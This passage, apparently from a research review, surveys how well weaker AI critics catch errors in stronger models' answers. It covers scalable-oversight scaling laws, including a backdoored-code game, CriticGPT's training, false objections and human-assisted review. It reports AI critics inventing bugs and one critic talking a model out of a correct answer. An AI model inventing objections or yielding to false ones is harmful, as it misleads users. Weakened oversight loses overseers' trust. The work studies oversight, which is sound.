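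Using a better checker did not help much when the answering model was strong. Zhou and colleagues had models answer each problem 64 times, used a checker to discard the answers it marked wrong, and measured the share of the remaining answers that were right. With strong answerers, neither GPT-4o nor the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B raised this share by more than about 10 percentage points. The cheap checker nearly matched the expensive one mainly because neither helped much. Checking helped weaker answerers far more. On one set of fairly easy math problems, GPT-4o reduced the gap between Google's Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters from 10.3 points to 2.5. So it may be cheaper to have the weak model answer and the strong one check, although the models tested are now old.

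### How much weaker a critic can be

A critic slightly weaker than the answerer should do better than one that is far weaker, and Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to describe how quickly the chances fall. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and the system it oversees, and give each side an Elo rating, as in chess. Under the usual Elo formula, the overseer's chance of winning is

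1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is the other side's lead in rating points. With no lead, the chance is 50%. A lead of 200 points reduces it to 24%, and a lead of 400 to 9%.

Each rating applies to one game and rises with general ability only over a middle range, where it rises in a straight line. Models below that range are too weak to play, so becoming slightly more capable doesn't help them. Models above it already play about as well as the game allows. If catching errors works the same way, a much weaker critic can still compete on tasks where both models are near the maximum rating, such as confirming that a list of conditions holds. On tasks where the critic is well below the maximum, each improvement in the answering model lowers the critic's chance of success.

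Engels and colleagues checked their model on a version of Nim, a game in which players take turns removing objects from piles, and then applied it to four other games, including debates and a game about backdoors hidden in code. The two sides in these games are opponents, so a critic that only has to find honest mistakes may do better than one would expect from the games. Critiques can also be partly right, which a win-or-loss result doesn't capture.

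The same work studies chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next. Smaller gaps in ability between models make each check more likely to succeed, but they require a longer chain, with more checks that can fail. If each check succeeds 90% of the time and one failure spoils the chain, a chain of three checks succeeds 73% of the time. When a person relies on a single cheap critic, one check has to cover the whole gap in ability, which makes that check less likely to succeed.

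### Scoring the flaw itself

A user needs to know where the error is, but so much research relies on verdicts because they are easy to score. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides solutions in fields such as medicine, science and mathematics, with experts' notes on their errors. A critic gets credit only if the error it names matches the expert's. This score is much closer to the catch rate than verdict accuracy is.

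The leading models of early 2025 matched or exceeded conservative estimates of human expert performance on most of these collections. Language models can therefore name specific flaws, and since small models have improved a good deal, some cheap ones can probably do it now too. But the flaws were not chosen to resemble the mistakes a current model would make when answering. Only some came from models' own mistakes, including all those in one of the medical collections. A critic that finds an error in an old model's diagnosis may still miss a mistake by a much better model, for the reasons Zhou and colleagues describe.

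It can also be hard to tell whether a critic has found the error. Suppose a solution assumes in step 2 that a number is positive and divides by its square root in step 5. One expert might mark step 2 and another step 5. *FindTheFlaws* found that the location of an error could be ambiguous even to someone who had both the correct answer and the flawed one. It also used a model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to compare critics' findings with the experts' notes, which adds errors of its own. The model could mark a critic wrong for describing a real flaw in different words, or for finding a second one that the expert missed.

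### Giving the critique to the stronger model

Another way to test a critique is to show it to the model that wrote the answer and see if the answer improves. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model critiqued a stronger model's solutions to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for high-school students. Working alone, the weaker model got 40% of the problems right and the stronger one got 71.67%. After revising its solutions using the critiques, the stronger model got 75%.

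The weaker critic improved the stronger model's answers, which the skeptics might not have expected, but the gain is small. The competition had 60 problems over the two years, so the scores correspond to 43 right answers before and 45 after. If only two results changed, both would be improvements by chance one time in four. The stronger model also did better with critiques when it had 16 attempts at each problem, solving 90% at least once instead of 86.67%, again a difference of two problems. The result is more convincing because *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* also reports gains on other tasks, and because critiques helped more than having the stronger model generate additional answers.

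Even a real gain doesn't prove that the critic found errors, because a model asked to revise its solution gets a second look at the problem and might find the mistake without any critique. Saunders and colleagues tested this by having models revise their own summaries, with and without first writing critiques of them. Critiques seemed to help only when the model wrote several and used the one it rated most helpful. With similar amounts of computation, writing several revisions without critiques and keeping the best appeared to work better. Small models gained little or nothing from revising, with or without critiques. A fair test of a weak critic therefore has to include a stronger model that revises its answer without help, and one that answers the question again from scratch.

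Critiques could also work as general hints. "Check whether 2028 is a leap year" is good advice about the tenant's question even if the critic never noticed that the answer had February wrong, and it would help an answerer that had not thought about leap years. To test for this, one could give the answerer a critique of one draft along with a different draft that contains a different mistake. If the critique helped just as much, most of its value would come from its information about the problem. If the benefit disappeared, that would be much better evidence that the critic had found an error.

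A user might also benefit from a hint, but a stronger model is better placed to use one because it may know enough to ignore a false objection and work out what a vague one means. The net gain of two problems is also small compared with the 17 that the stronger model had got wrong. The critic may have identified more of those errors than the revisions fixed, or the revisions may have fixed several and spoiled some right answers. The final scores don't show which of these happened, but the difference matters a great deal to someone who reads the critiques directly.

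In one experiment in *Critique-GRPO* (2025), a strong model that learned from a weaker model's corrections scored 65.55% on average, compared with 63.75% for a standard method that uses only numerical scores as feedback. The weaker model based its corrections on critiques that included the right answers. The experiment therefore shows that a weak model can write a useful correction once it knows the answer, but it doesn't test whether a weak model can find errors when neither it nor the user knows the answer, which is the situation considered here.

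### Questions without a checkable answer

All these tests depend on someone knowing the right answer, or at least what is wrong with the given one. Many people use chatbots for questions that have no answer key, such as which of two plans to pursue. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on a question of this kind. It gave them 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers themselves would agree with the answers counted as correct an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and others scored as low as 41%, when guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, each score could be off by about 10 points in either direction, so even the best result was only slightly better than chance.

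The models judged proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 and did not have to write critiques. Several of the judges were newer and more capable than Opus 4.6, so this was not a test of weaker critics. That makes the results more discouraging for a cheap critic, because if a leading model can barely tell which proposal experts prefer, a weaker one is unlikely to give reliable advice about it. A weaker model might still find a specific flaw, such as an experiment with no control group, which a researcher could confirm without trusting the model's overall judgment.

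Two of the mistakes that Baig and colleagues found would also affect critics. Some models changed their estimate of which proposal was better by up to 25 percentage points when the two appeared in the opposite order. Models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. It scored 60% overall, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models did 17 points better on these same-question pairs. A critic with the same tendency would object to a good answer because it departs from the wording of the user's question, and accept a poor one that sticks to it.

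The human score comes from researchers who had discussed the proposals in pairs, while the models had no such discussion. When the researchers first rated the proposals on their own, they agreed only 53% of the time. Pairs then discussed their ratings and could revise them. Baig and colleagues kept only judgments in which a researcher was strongly confident and rated one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale. In a LessWrong exchange about *TASTE*, a member of the team accepted that it would be fairer to say that the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked the proposals over. For the many proposals on which experts disagree even after discussion, it isn't clear what a correct objection would be, so a catch rate means little.

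Models do much better at research decisions when they can see the results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments for eight problems in AI research, and a separate coding agent ran the experiments and reported back. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score, although with only eight problems the true advantage could be anywhere from slight to fourfold. Baig and colleagues did not test this model, so part of the difference from their results may come from its being newer. But it could also change course after a bad guess led to a disappointing result, which the judges of proposals could not do. A cheap critic that can run the code it is reviewing, or look up the law that an answer cites, can correct its guesses in the same way before it comments.

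## How often critics object to something that is right

A critic that finds real errors can still waste users' time, or mislead them, by objecting to things that are right. OpenAI had this problem with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that it trained in 2024 to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT is long out of date, and it came from the same family as the model it criticized, so it was not a weaker critic in the sense used here. But *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) explains in detail how OpenAI trained it, what it got wrong and how OpenAI tried to stop it from inventing bugs.

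### Training a critic on planted bugs

A critic that learns from people's ratings needs raters who can tell a good critique from a bad one. Raters often can't do this when they don't know what is wrong with the code themselves. OpenAI's solution was to plant the errors:

1. A contractor edited a piece of ChatGPT's code to add a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had found it in a code review. To keep the bugs hard, contractors ran an existing critic on the code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
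2. The same contractor compared three model-written critiques of the altered code with their own description of the bug. They rated whether each critique found the planted bug, whether it missed anything else serious, whether it contained nitpicks or invented bugs, and how good it was overall.
3. OpenAI trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the overall ratings.
4. The critic wrote new critiques, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring critiques more likely.

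Planting bugs made the ratings more consistent, because contractors could check each critique against a known error. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in OpenAI's automated tests. But CriticGPT learned to look for the sort of bug that contractors plant, and to pass over many types of error that they rarely planted. Planted bugs were also more serious on average than the ones reviewers had caught in ChatGPT's normal output.

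CriticGPT found many more planted bugs than experienced contractors did, though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. For bugs that ChatGPT had introduced itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to contractors' in 63% of comparisons.

### Critic training compared with a bigger model

McAleese and colleagues repeated the training with models of several sizes. Larger models missed fewer planted bugs, and at every size the trained critics missed fewer than ordinary ChatGPT models that were only instructed to write a critique. McAleese and colleagues extended the trend for ordinary models and estimated that such a model would need about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to match CriticGPT.

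Developers usually increase a model's size and the amount of text it learns from together. If both grow in proportion, 30 times the computation gives a model about 5.5 times as large, since 5.5 × 5.5 is roughly 30. The cost of running a model rises roughly with its size, so a specialized critic might do the same work for about a fifth of the cost per token. That would be a large saving, though smaller than the 30-fold difference in computation suggests.

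The estimate applies only to planted bugs, which the critic had trained on. On ChatGPT's own bugs, CriticGPT could be less thorough than the production version of ChatGPT, which had more training overall. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training, it found more of these bugs and made fewer false claims. So critic training also helps with natural errors, but probably by less than a factor of 30. A small critic would benefit most in a narrow field where its developer can produce many examples of the errors that matter. It is much harder to train a critic for someone who asks a chatbot about leases one day and medicines the next.

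Critics may also need to be above a minimum size. OpenAI trained separate models only to classify code as altered or unaltered, and the small ones did poorly. But how well models classify code is an imperfect guide to how well they criticize it. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still found the planted bug about 54% of the time.

### Invented bugs and nitpicks

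One of CriticGPT's published critiques contains a valuable objection and a poor one. The task was to write a function that opens files only if they are in a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with those characters. The first objection was that this is insecure, because a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would also pass. The second was that the function didn't let users write to files, which the task didn't require. A programmer would recognize the second objection as a nitpick, but a user who can't program would see two objections stated with equal confidence.

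McAleese and colleagues compared how often critiques contained nitpicks or invented bugs when reviewing bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code. Contractors working alone had by far the lowest rate, followed by contractors working with CriticGPT, CriticGPT alone, and prompted ChatGPT. CriticGPT's rate was substantially lower than ChatGPT's but much higher than that of contractors alone.

The comparison may make people look more accurate than they are, because raters judged whether a critique contained *at least one* nitpick or invented bug, and contractors made fewer comments. If each comment has a 10% chance of being invented, 10% of critiques with one comment will contain an invented bug, compared with 34% of critiques with four. Raters also agreed less about what counted as a nitpick than about whether a critique mentioned a known bug, so the nitpick rates are less certain than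 the catch rates.

A bigger limitation is that all this code had a known bug, so the comparison shows how much noise comes with criticism of wrong answers, but not how often CriticGPT would object to a right one. McAleese and colleagues came closer to measuring this when they ran CriticGPT on a large number of ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique in front of them. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

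CriticGPT found real errors that people had missed, but about three out of four of its objections to these answers were false, minor or unconvincing. The true precision could be lower if the critiques persuaded some reviewers of problems that didn't exist, or higher if reviewers rejected valid objections they didn't understand.

### Why longer critiques catch more and invent more

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug and also more likely to include something false. Models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. We would expect this if a critic has several possible objections, some more likely to be right than others. Suppose it has four, with chances of 70%, 40%, 15% and 5% of being right. If it reports only the first, the user gets on average 0.7 valid objections and 0.3 false ones. If it reports all four, the user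 gets 1.3 valid and 2.7 false. The last two objections make the critique look more thorough, but they add only 0.2 valid objections on average, along with 1.8 false ones.

The developer thus has to decide how much a critic should report, and OpenAI built a search method called Force Sampling Beam Search to control this. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a passage that it quotes from the answer. The search inserts the mark that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to choose a passage and comment on it. The critic does this four times, and the reward model picks the best two drafts. The critic then adds another comment to each of these in four different ways, which makes eight new drafts, and the search again keeps the best two. After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 drafts. The search chooses the one with the highest value of

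reward + b × number of highlighted passages

where the reward is the reward model's score and b is a bonus for length that the developer sets. Take a draft with two comments and a reward of 1.0, and another with four comments and a reward of 0.7. With b at 0.1, the short one wins by 1.2 to 1.1. With b at 0.2, the long one wins by 1.5 to 1.4. In OpenAI's tests, different bonuses produced critiques with about two to five comments on average. A developer can therefore get a cautious or a thorough critic without training a new one.

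The search, which picks the best of 28 drafts, also gave longer critiques with fewer false claims than CriticGPT would otherwise have written at that length. But it can only choose among the critic's drafts. With ordinary ChatGPT as the critic, it made critiques more thorough but never very precise. It also multiplies the cost of each review, which offsets some of the savings from a cheap critic. McAleese and colleagues wrote that even with the search, the rate of nitpicks and invented bugs was "still quite high", and that they did not know what balance between thoroughness and false claims would be best for the people reading the critiques.

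### False objections from newer and smaller critics

A later paper, *LEDGE* (2026), directly measured how often critics object to correct work. It tested critics that compare a generated image with the request for it and tell an editing program what to change. Of 2,212 images, 888 were correct. An open model from the Qwen family, working from instructions alone, asked for changes to 22.0% of the correct images and diagnosed 33.3% of the faulty ones exactly. After training on examples with known errors, the same model asked for changes to 6.5% of the correct images and diagnosed 70.8% of the faulty ones. Training can therefore improve both rates at once, whereas adjusting the length of a critique cannot.

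The improvement would matter a great deal to someone using a model that is rarely wrong. If the model got only 5% of answers wrong, a critic with the untrained model's rates would be right in about 7% of its objections, and one with the trained model's rates in about 36%. The second figure may be too high for chatbot answers, because the image requests followed fixed templates, and a critic can learn which mistakes usually go with which template. In *LEDGE*, a baseline critic asked for changes to 65 correct images, and with nobody checking its objections, the editing program spoiled 23 of them.

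Some small or lightly trained critics rarely object to correct answers. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model that criticized its own reasoning in mathematics accepted 98.8% of its correct answers after its first stage of training. But it marked only 4% of all its answers as wrong, when 29% were, which implies it caught about a tenth of its wrong answers. When the training also rewarded accurate criticism, the share it marked as wrong rose to 21%.

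The weakest critic in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) also approved too readily, often restating the answerer's argument in polished language and declaring it correct. In another example from the same experiments, the answerer had correctly counted 17 circles in a geometry problem. The critic objected that the count must be smaller, citing the nine-point circle, which passes through nine special points of any triangle. The theorem is true but did not support the objection. The answerer gave in and changed 17 to 7. A user who looked up the nine-point circle would have found that it exists and might have given in as well. These cases were picked as clear illustrations, so they don't show how often such errors happen.

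How often critics object to something that is right also depends on what they object to. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) had AI systems review clean scientific papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, and had a panel judge their objections. In astrophysics, the panel found fewer than 9% of objections clearly false for every system except two built on open-weight models, which anyone can download. But it rejected 30% of the leading systems' objections to the mathematics in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of their general comments. A general comment, such as a request for more discussion of limitations, is hard to get wrong and often not very useful. To object to an equation, the critic has to do the mathematics, which is where a weaker model is most likely to fail.

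A critic's precision can fall even when it raises fewer false objections. When GPT-5.5 received more structured instructions for reviewing the machine-learning papers, its objections fell from 131 to 69 and the false ones from 12 to 9. The share that were false rose from 9% to 13%, because most of the objections that disappeared were general comments that were unlikely to be wrong. A researcher whose paper was being reviewed would probably prefer the shorter review, since it has fewer false objections and takes about half as long to read.

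A critic can be right to object to a correct answer, because the reasoning behind it may be faulty. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a critic rejected the reasoning in 181 of 195 solutions with correct final answers. People who checked eight of these rejections agreed with all eight. The models had reached the right answer using relationships that did not hold or theorems that did not apply. Eight is a small sample, and about 12% of the rejections concerned facts that the text of the problem did not settle, so the critic may sometimes have been too strict. Still, experiments that count every objection to a correct final answer as false will make critics look worse than they are. These objections help a student learning geometry, who wants to know about the faulty step, but they may lead someone who only needs the length of a side to throw away a correct number.

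### Which kind of bad critique does the most harm

In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) used video captions to test whether critics do more damage by missing errors or by inventing them. A model drafted each caption, a trained expert critiqued it, and the model used the critique to revise it. Cen and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on the drafts, critiques and revised captions.

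To see which qualities of a critique mattered, they had another model damage the experts' critiques in one way at a time. If an expert had written that a man was wearing black, not white, an inaccurate version would say he was wearing blue, not white, and a vague version would say only that he was not wearing white. An incomplete version would leave out one of the critique's corrections. Where the caption was already right, the inaccurate version added a false objection. The table gives the results for models trained on each version. Caption and critique scores measure how closely the wording overlaps with the experts' versions, from 0 to 100.

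| Critiques used in training | Caption score | Picks the better of two captions | Critique score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' critiques, undamaged | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Vague | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| Inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |

Inaccurate critiques did the most harm on all three measures. The model trained on them was slightly worse than chance at picking the better caption, and its own captions were no better than those of a model trained without critiques, which scored 12.0. But omissions were nearly as harmful for captions, so the results don't support a critic that avoids false objections by rarely objecting.

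The difference between vague and inaccurate critiques may be the most useful one for designing a critic. In the example of the man's clothes, both versions identify the error and neither gives the right color, but the inaccurate one adds a wrong color. A critic that suspects a mistake but doesn't know the correction would do better to say only "he is not wearing white". These scores reflect what a model learned from thousands of critiques it could not check. Inaccurate critiques may do less harm to a person who reads a single critique and checks it against the video.

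### How code reviewers hold back false objections

Programmers now deal with AI critics every day. When someone proposes a change to a program, called a pull request, an AI reviewer comments on it before the change goes in. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's reviewer, which was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day by October 2025. They say that CriticGPT had not been suitable for practical use, and that they deliberately gave up some catch rate to make the new reviewer more precise, because programmers stop using a noisy one. The reviewer should comment only if the expected benefit is positive:

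p·S − V − (1−p)·F > 0

Here p is the chance that the comment is correct, S is the cost it saves if it is, V is the cost of checking it, and F is the extra damage done by a false alarm. Solving for p gives a minimum level of confidence:

p > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If missing a bug would waste an hour later, the reviewer should mention it when it is at least 21% sure. If missing it would waste only 10 minutes, the reviewer should be at least 75% sure. The reviewer should not mention nitpicks that would waste less than the 5 minutes needed to check the comment, even when it is certain they are right.

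The formula also suggests that a critic should be more careful with users who know less. If checking takes 45 minutes instead of 5, the minimum for the hour-long bug rises from 21% to 79%. Even experts can take that long. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz recalls thinking a comment on some old code was wrong and discovering only after an hour that the reviewer had been right. Experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate the reviewer also found it hard to judge comments on code that wasn't theirs.

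Precision is hard to measure in practice. Programmers at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Some of the other comments are probably valid but not worth acting on, and programmers may make some changes because accepting a false objection is easier than arguing with it.

Trębacz and colleagues found that when GPT-5 was given only the changed lines of a program, it found many important bugs but also raised many false alarms. When it could also read the rest of the program and run it, it found more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms. A chatbot critic given only a question and an answer is in the same position as GPT-5 with only the changed lines.

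The researchers also varied how many tokens the reviewer could use to think before commenting. With a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, it still found a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed. A larger budget mostly reduced false alarms, so a cheaper critic may add more false objections than missed errors. However, the same underlying model wrote and reviewed the code, so the experiment tested the effect of less thinking, not less knowledge. As the budget shrank, the reviewer's catch rate also fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people.

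Anthropic's code review system filters objections after AI agents raise them. Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that several agents look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and the system ranks the remaining findings by severity. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that its engineers mark fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. The true rate of false findings is probably higher, since a busy engineer may ignore a false finding without marking it. The process is expensive, at $15–25 for an average review.

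Voting works best when the voters make different mistakes. Suppose half of the first agents' findings are false, and each of three voters accepts 80% of valid findings and 30% of false ones. A majority vote raises the share of accepted findings that are valid from 50% to 81% if the voters' mistakes are unrelated, but only to 73%, the same as with one voter, if all three always vote the same way. The developer paddo (2026) points out in *Claude Reviewing Claude* that all the voters in Anthropic's system are versions of Claude. In paddo's own projects, models from other companies reviewed changes that Claude had already reviewed, and 45 of their 51 reviews found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed. But Claude judged about one in four of the other models' findings to be wrong. Paddo's logs are informal, many of the reviews covered the same few changes, and some of the bugs may have been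 introduced after Claude's review.

A cheaper kind of vote asks one model at a time and stops as soon as one approves the answer. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) recommends this for checking the output of educational software, where real failures were so rare that false alarms far outnumbered them even at a 1% false alarm rate. Most answers are fine and the first model approves them, so the panel costs little more than a single critic. If three critics each object to 10% of right answers and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will object to only 0.1%. But if each catches 60% of wrong answers, and these catches are also unrelated, the panel will catch only 22%, well below the minimum of one third in the earlier example.

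Repeating a review makes false objections more likely. If a critic falsely objects to correct work 10% of the time, the chance of at least one false objection is 27% after three independent reviews and over 99% after 50. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one change at Anthropic went through more than 50 rounds of review in a night. According to paddo, Anthropic's reviewer now stops after three rounds, and the author is then asked to rethink the change. Anthropic's product manual, *Code Review*, suggests that customers allow at most five nitpicks per review and none after the first round, and that they require the reviewer to cite the exact line of code behind any claim about how a program behaves.

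## Do people find more errors with a critic's help?

People list more flaws in an answer when they can read a critic's comments. But users need to decide whether the answer is right, and experiments on whether critics help with that have had mixed results. Nearly all of those experiments used a critic about as strong as the model that wrote the answer.

### Looking for flaws in summaries

Besides rating models' critiques, Saunders and colleagues tested whether the critiques helped people find flaws. They gave contractors a text of several pages and a summary of one aspect of it, and asked them to list every flaw they could find in the summary. In half the tasks, the contractors also saw up to eight critiques from the team's best model, each with the model's own estimate of how helpful it was. Contractors could copy a critique into their list with one click and then edit it.

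The contractors worked for OpenAI by the hour and were fluent in English. They had no time limit and were told to take long enough to cover every possible flaw at least 90% of the time. The critic was trained on critiques by the same group of people, so part of its help came from their own earlier work.

The model that wrote the critiques also wrote some of the summaries, so for those the critic was as strong as the answerer. Contractors wrote the rest, some honestly and some to mislead, with flaws that were hard to notice. With the critiques, contractors reported about 50% more flaws overall, and more in each of the three kinds of summary. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's summaries, up from 54%, and their average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but some were more serious. Each additional flaw took them about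 a minute.

The contractors might have copied false critiques into their lists, so Saunders and colleagues asked the people who had written the misleading summaries, and knew which flaws they had planted, to check the lists. Contractors had found the planted flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with eight, which is still less than half. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the 18-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

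On the misleading summaries, the critic was arguably weaker than the people involved. People wrote these summaries, and in a separate comparison, raters found the model's critiques helpful much less often than people's. That comparison favored people because it used only summaries in which people had already found a flaw. Still, it suggests that a critic can help someone who is better at criticism, provided it notices different things.

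The researchers also judged whether each reported flaw was real. The valid share was almost the same in both groups, at 71% with critiques and 73% without. Contractors reported 0.96 valid flaws per summary with critiques and 0.62 without. These figures imply that they also reported about 0.39 invalid flaws per summary with critiques and 0.23 without, so the critiques added roughly two valid flaws for every invalid one.

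A user would get a worse ratio, because every one of these summaries contained a planted flaw. In a summary with nothing wrong, the same critic could only have raised invalid or trivial points. The experiment included no summaries known to be right, so it did not measure any harm critiques do when an answer is right.

An earlier trial varied the number of critiques. Contractors reported 0.74 flaws per summary without help, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight, so the second four added almost as much as the first four. These figures count all reported flaws, valid or not. The average time per summary stayed at about six minutes.

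Saunders and colleagues had first tried a task closer to a user's, in which contractors compared answers and decided which was better. They treated the combined judgment of five people who had no help as the correct verdict. Human-written critiques made contractors more accurate, but the model's critiques produced only small gains that could have been chance. The team dropped this task because measuring an effect would have taken far more work, and chose flaw-finding partly because they expected it to show an effect most easily. The 50% increase therefore comes from a task that suits critics well. The comparison task may have understated how much critics help, though, because a contractor who noticed a flaw that all five people had missed would have been marked wrong.

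### Reviewing code with CriticGPT

OpenAI's 2024 experiments with CriticGPT used harder material and more experienced people. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python, the language of most of the code. They could run the code and look things up. In some tasks, McAleese and colleagues filled in the review with CriticGPT's comments before the contractor started. Contractors often kept these comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own. Other contractors then compared the finished reviews without knowing who had written them.

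Contractors reviewing bugs that ChatGPT had made itself wrote more comprehensive reviews with CriticGPT's help than alone. Raters preferred the assisted reviews to unassisted ones in 60% of comparisons. But raters preferred CriticGPT's own reviews to unassisted ones about as often, and the assisted reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. The contractors helped by filtering out false claims. Assisted reviews had fewer of them than equally comprehensive reviews from CriticGPT alone, whatever its settings.

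McAleese and colleagues thought contractors working alone missed bugs partly because they wrote fewer comments and partly because they didn't know the software libraries the code used. A small critic would be less help with the second problem, since small models recall fewer obscure facts. A user who can't program also has no good way to filter the critic's comments. The contractors could filter them, but they spent around 50 minutes on a typical review.

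Even experts filter imperfectly. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the ratings that a panel of AI judges gave to teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If users filtered a critic's objections equally well, they would keep 27 of the 30 valid objections and 53 of the 95 false ones in the earlier example, which would raise precision from 24% to 34%. Noticing an error also didn't always affect what the experts did. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI's rating was wrong and 17% where it was right.

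### Answers that a first rater called flawless

When people rechecked "flawless" ChatGPT answers, they marked down 24% with CriticGPT's critiques and 6% without. This fourfold difference may not be due entirely to the critiques, because the two percentages describe different sets of answers. The 6% refers to "flawless" answers in general, while the 24% refers only to those that CriticGPT had faulted, which probably contained more errors to begin with.

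In an invented example, a second rater without help would mark down 60 of 1,000 answers (6%), and CriticGPT faults 250 answers, including all 60. Reviewers who ignored its critiques would still mark down 60 of the 250 (24%), even though the critiques hadn't helped anyone see an error. If CriticGPT instead faulted all 1,000 answers and reviewers then marked down 240 (also 24%), the critiques would have led people to mark down four times as many answers.

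The reviewers had also read the critique, which may have lowered their ratings even when the objection was wrong. A fair test would give two groups of reviewers the same faulted answers and show the critiques to only one group. CriticGPT would be useful even if its critiques made no difference. In the first version of the example, it reduces the answers worth rechecking from 1,000 to 250 without losing any of the errors a second rater would find. A cheap critic could do the same for a user who has time to check only a few answers.

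### Deciding which answer is right

In another test by McAleese and colleagues, critiques made no significant difference to how often contractors picked the correct solution. Each contractor saw two solutions to a hard competition-style programming problem, one that passed all its tests and one that failed. They read a critique of each and had 20 minutes to choose, without being able to run the code.

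This is the closest OpenAI came to testing a weaker critic. ChatGPT rarely solved these problems, so the team generated many solutions to get one that worked, but made only one attempt at each critique. The critics mostly missed the bugs, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that this difference in computing explains the result. The critic was also an early version without the search method that later made CriticGPT more thorough. Contractors' accuracy fell steeply on the harder problems, so better critiques had plenty of room to help.

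Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, found small gains on multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams in mathematics and English. The 32 participants were university graduates, most of whom had worked full-time labeling data. Some answered alone, some saw two answers from a Qwen model, and some also saw the model's two critiques of those answers. In a final version, participants also saw the model's critiques of its critiques. The table gives the share of questions they answered correctly.

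| Test and model | Alone | With the model's answers | With answers and critiques | With critiques of the critiques too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72 billion parameters | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7 billion parameters | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the model's answers. The critiques added two, one and five right answers out of 64, and adding another layer of criticism reversed some of these gains. All three differences were in the same direction, but they are small enough that they could be due to chance.

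Wen and colleagues also ran a version in which people wrote all the answers and critiques. Critiques raised accuracy by 1.6 to 8.1 points on five tests. But a majority vote among people who had seen only the answers, which took about the same total effort, came within about 4 points of the accuracy with critiques on every test and matched it on one. Part of a critique's benefit may therefore come from adding another opinion, which a user could also get by asking the question again.

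### Debates and single advisers

Debate experiments also provide evidence about critics, because a debate resembles an answer followed by an objection. The main differences are that, in a debate, the two sides are equally strong, each can reply to the other, and the answer under attack is wrong half the time.

In Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 members of the public judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical. They first gave a verdict, then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o arguing for opposite sides or one copy arguing for a side chosen at random. The share of correct verdicts rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after questioning a single copy.

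The sessions with one adviser are especially useful here, because the adviser sometimes acted as a critic of the person's verdict:

| What the adviser did | Sessions | Judges who were right afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Argued against a wrong verdict | 83 | 74.7% |
| Argued against a right verdict | 140 | 49.3% |
| Supported a right verdict | 135 | 89.6% |
| Supported a wrong verdict | 90 | 18.9% |

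A valid objection changed about 75% of wrong verdicts, and a false objection changed about 51% of right ones. People could tell the two apart to some extent, but half of those who had been right gave in to a bad argument. At these rates, an objection does more good than harm only if

0.747·p > 0.507·(1−p)

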